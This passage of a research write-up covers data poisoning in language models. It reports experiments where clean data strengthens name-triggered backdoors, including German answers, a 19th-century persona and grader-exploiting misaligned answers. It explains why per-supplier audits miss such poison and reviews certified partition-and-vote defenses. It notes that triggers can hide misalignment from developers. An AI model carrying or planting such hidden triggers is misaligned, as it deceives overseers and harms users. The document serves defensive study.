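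The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on control prompts. The table shows this result and four others, with all rates measured on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Experiment | Behavior measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
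|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4B | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Inoculation prompt, Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits, small classifier | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird-name experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. The poisoned answers, again given to Michael, were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. The clean answers, given to James or Alice, were names from the same book that are still in use. Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones made the model discuss unrelated subjects as if it lived in the 19th century, but only when the prompt mentioned Michael.

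In the inoculation experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited a flawed grading rule, under a system prompt that asked the model only to satisfy the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. The mixture that produced 15.7% misaligned answers contained only 194 poisoned examples but had a stronger effect than 970 poisoned examples alone. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

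In the digit experiment, the classifier learned to read the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in the corner, with or without clean examples in the training data. Adding clean examples made this backdoor spread to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had the patch in training.

### Controls for training time and the kind of clean data

A larger dataset also means more training steps, which could strengthen a backdoor even without clean data. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, and the model never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for almost as many steps produced at most 4% German answers. The inoculation and digit experiments used the same number of steps in every run.

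The effect requires a feature that separates the poison from the clean data. When the researchers removed the names from all the number lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca reduced German answers to zero, though replacing only half did not. In the inoculation experiment, Alpaca data still raised misalignment to 9.7%, while math problems had no such effect.

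Learning the backdoor also takes a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 made the model answer in German 18% of the time by the end of training, and 1,500 made it do so 70% of the time. The minimum seems to depend on batch size, because the model rarely learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists when batches averaged fewer than one poisoned list each.

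### Why clean data can strengthen a trigger

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers always appears together with the name Michael, so the model could attribute the German behavior to either. Let t be the part it attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the name, with the full behavior equal to 1. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimizes

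n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is small when the task and the name together account for the behavior. The second comes from the clean examples, which contain the task but not the behavior, so they push t toward zero. q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The last two terms are the penalty. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is a stronger feature than the name, so a smaller change in the task's weight has the same effect.

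Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

(a + q·n_c)t = c·g = n_p(1 − t − g)

It follows that t = cg/(a + q·n_c) and 1 − t − g = cg/n_p. Adding t, g and the remainder must give 1, so

1 = g[1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Ordinary questions can contain the name but not the number task, so g is the part of the behavior that appears in ordinary chat. The paper calls it L:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

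The table uses a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the name (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the penalty for attributing the behavior to the name is 30 times the penalty for attributing it to the task, so almost all of the behavior is attributed to the task. Clean examples make the penalty for the task the larger of the two. The constants are illustrative, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% means little.

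The formula accounts for several of the results. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), adding more of it leaves L unchanged. If there are too few poisoned examples, L stays low however much clean data the developer adds. With 500, for example, L can't exceed 0.25.

Measurements of the model's internal representations also fit this pattern. After training on poisoned examples alone, the representation of an ordinary prompt shifted slightly in the direction associated with German, whether or not the prompt included the name Michael. When clean examples were added to the training data, the shift was six times as large for prompts with Michael and close to zero for prompts with other names.

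The formula wrongly implies that poison alone never works, since L stays below a/(a + c), or about 0.03, regardless of n_p. Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from poison alone when it had 50,000 or more lists. The formula also doesn't account for why extra clean data weakened the backdoor when poisoned examples became too rare in each batch.

### Rank, optimizer and other limits

A low LoRA rank didn't prevent homeopathic learning. With Gemma-3-4B and 15,000 lists of each kind, every rank from 1 to 64 led to German answers at average peak rates of 83 to 94%. Full fine-tuning also taught the backdoor in all nine runs, but in six of them the model lost it later in training. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate five times lower than LoRA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

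The choice of optimizer made more difference. AdamW, used in the main experiments, adjusts the step size for each weight, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't. With SGD, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird-name experiment, the model trained with SGD picked up some of the 19th-century behavior, but showed it about equally with and without the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues caution that the SGD runs may have trained too little, so this isn't yet good evidence for SGD as a defense.

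The language experiments used two small models and poison the researchers built themselves. The effect also varied between groups of runs. In a training set of 30,000 lists with 30% poison, the average rate of German answers was 59% in one group and 37% in another. The bird-name figures are probably too high, because a person checked 220 of the answers the automatic judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55% of them.

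A dataset of risky financial advice didn't show the effect, since it made models misaligned even without clean data. Adding clean data and a trigger mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, which would still make it harder for a developer to find.

### Auditing one data source at a time

A developer who buys data from several suppliers might fine-tune a test model on each supplier's data and approve every source that does no harm. Homeopathic learning can defeat this check. In the German experiment, the poisoned lists and the clean lists would each pass on their own, even if the developer happened to test prompts with the name Michael.

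Removing one source at a time from the full mixture would be misleading in a different way. The backdoor disappears when either the poisoned lists or the clean ones are removed, so both suppliers would appear responsible.

Testing each source together with clean data of the same kind would be better, but the developer would still need the right trigger to see the behavior. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. They haven't tested this as a defense, though the German behavior disappeared when they removed the names. A subject area would be much harder to standardize. If one specialized model supplies all the medical answers and others supply the rest, medicine could become the trigger.

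Developers who dilute suspicious data with clean examples also need to choose those examples carefully. Balanced examples about a politician can weaken a slant against that politician because they contain the trigger. Clean examples that match the task but lack the trigger can strengthen the slant.

### Guarantees from splitting the data and voting

Partition-and-vote defenses don't try to identify the poison. The simplest version divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model whose group contains it. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, no k poisoned examples can change the result as long as

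V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of 2 is there because a corrupted model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, but it assumes a single poisoned example is enough to control a model.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend this to generated text by having the models vote on each token. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result to a different valid tool call. Voting produced the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared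 with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

The guarantee was much weaker for DPO training on Anthropic's preference data divided into only 20 groups. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token of the answer could not change.

| Poisoned pairs | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% |
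| 7 | 58.5% | 26.8% | 50.2% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

Training twenty models on separate groups of data gives no guarantee against ten poisoned pairs, because the pairs could fall in ten different groups and corrupt half the models. Even if every model agrees, a guarantee against 50 poisoned examples needs at least 101 groups, and one against 250 needs at least 501. Adding groups leaves each model with less training data.

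A second certificate from Ghitu and Wicker considers 100 prompts together and calculates how many of them the same poison could turn toward a harmful first token. With nine poisoned pairs, it certifies that 93 to 99% of prompts are protected, compared with 26 to 55% when the calculation treats each prompt separately. However, the printed formula lets the attacker change only the votes of models that already favor the harmful token, when it should be the votes of models that don't. If the code contains the same error, these figures are too high.

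Voting can also help where the guarantee doesn't apply. In an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to promote Tesla, voting among 20 models cut the success rate on OLMo-1B from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7%. Poisoned pairs still made up 10% of each model's data, but each model saw only a twentieth as many of them, which may have been too few to teach the behavior. However, Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. They measured their certified rates on ordinary prompts, where the models may agree more than they would on a prompt with a trigger.

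*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits the training data by word instead of by example. A hash function assigns each word to one of m groups, always the same one. Each classifier trains on all the examples but uses only the words in its own group, sorted into a fixed order so that sentence structure can't act as a trigger. A trigger word can therefore corrupt only one classifier, however many poisoned examples contain it. The table shows how many trigger words the guarantee covers with seven classifiers and two possible labels.

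| Vote | Trigger words covered |
|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 3 |
| 6 to 1 | 2 |
| 5 to 2 | 1 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 |

The guarantee applies only to the trigger. If the attacker also flipped labels, the vote is guaranteed only to match what it would be with no trigger and the same number of random label errors, so the errors can still lower accuracy.

A clean-label attack on SST-2 with a word trigger succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of five existing defenses. To improve accuracy in practice, Pei and colleagues also developed variants that keep the word order and let each classifier read the whole test sentence, but these variants lack TextGuard's formal guarantee.

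A trigger made of two words in different messages can corrupt two classifiers, so the guarantee holds only if the vote is at least 6 to 1. A trigger sentence with seven different words would reach four or five of the seven groups on average, which is already a majority. Using more groups would help, but an SST-2 review has only about 19 words, so each of the seven classifiers already sees fewer than three. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that is a topic or an emotion, however many groups there are, because it has no fixed list of words.
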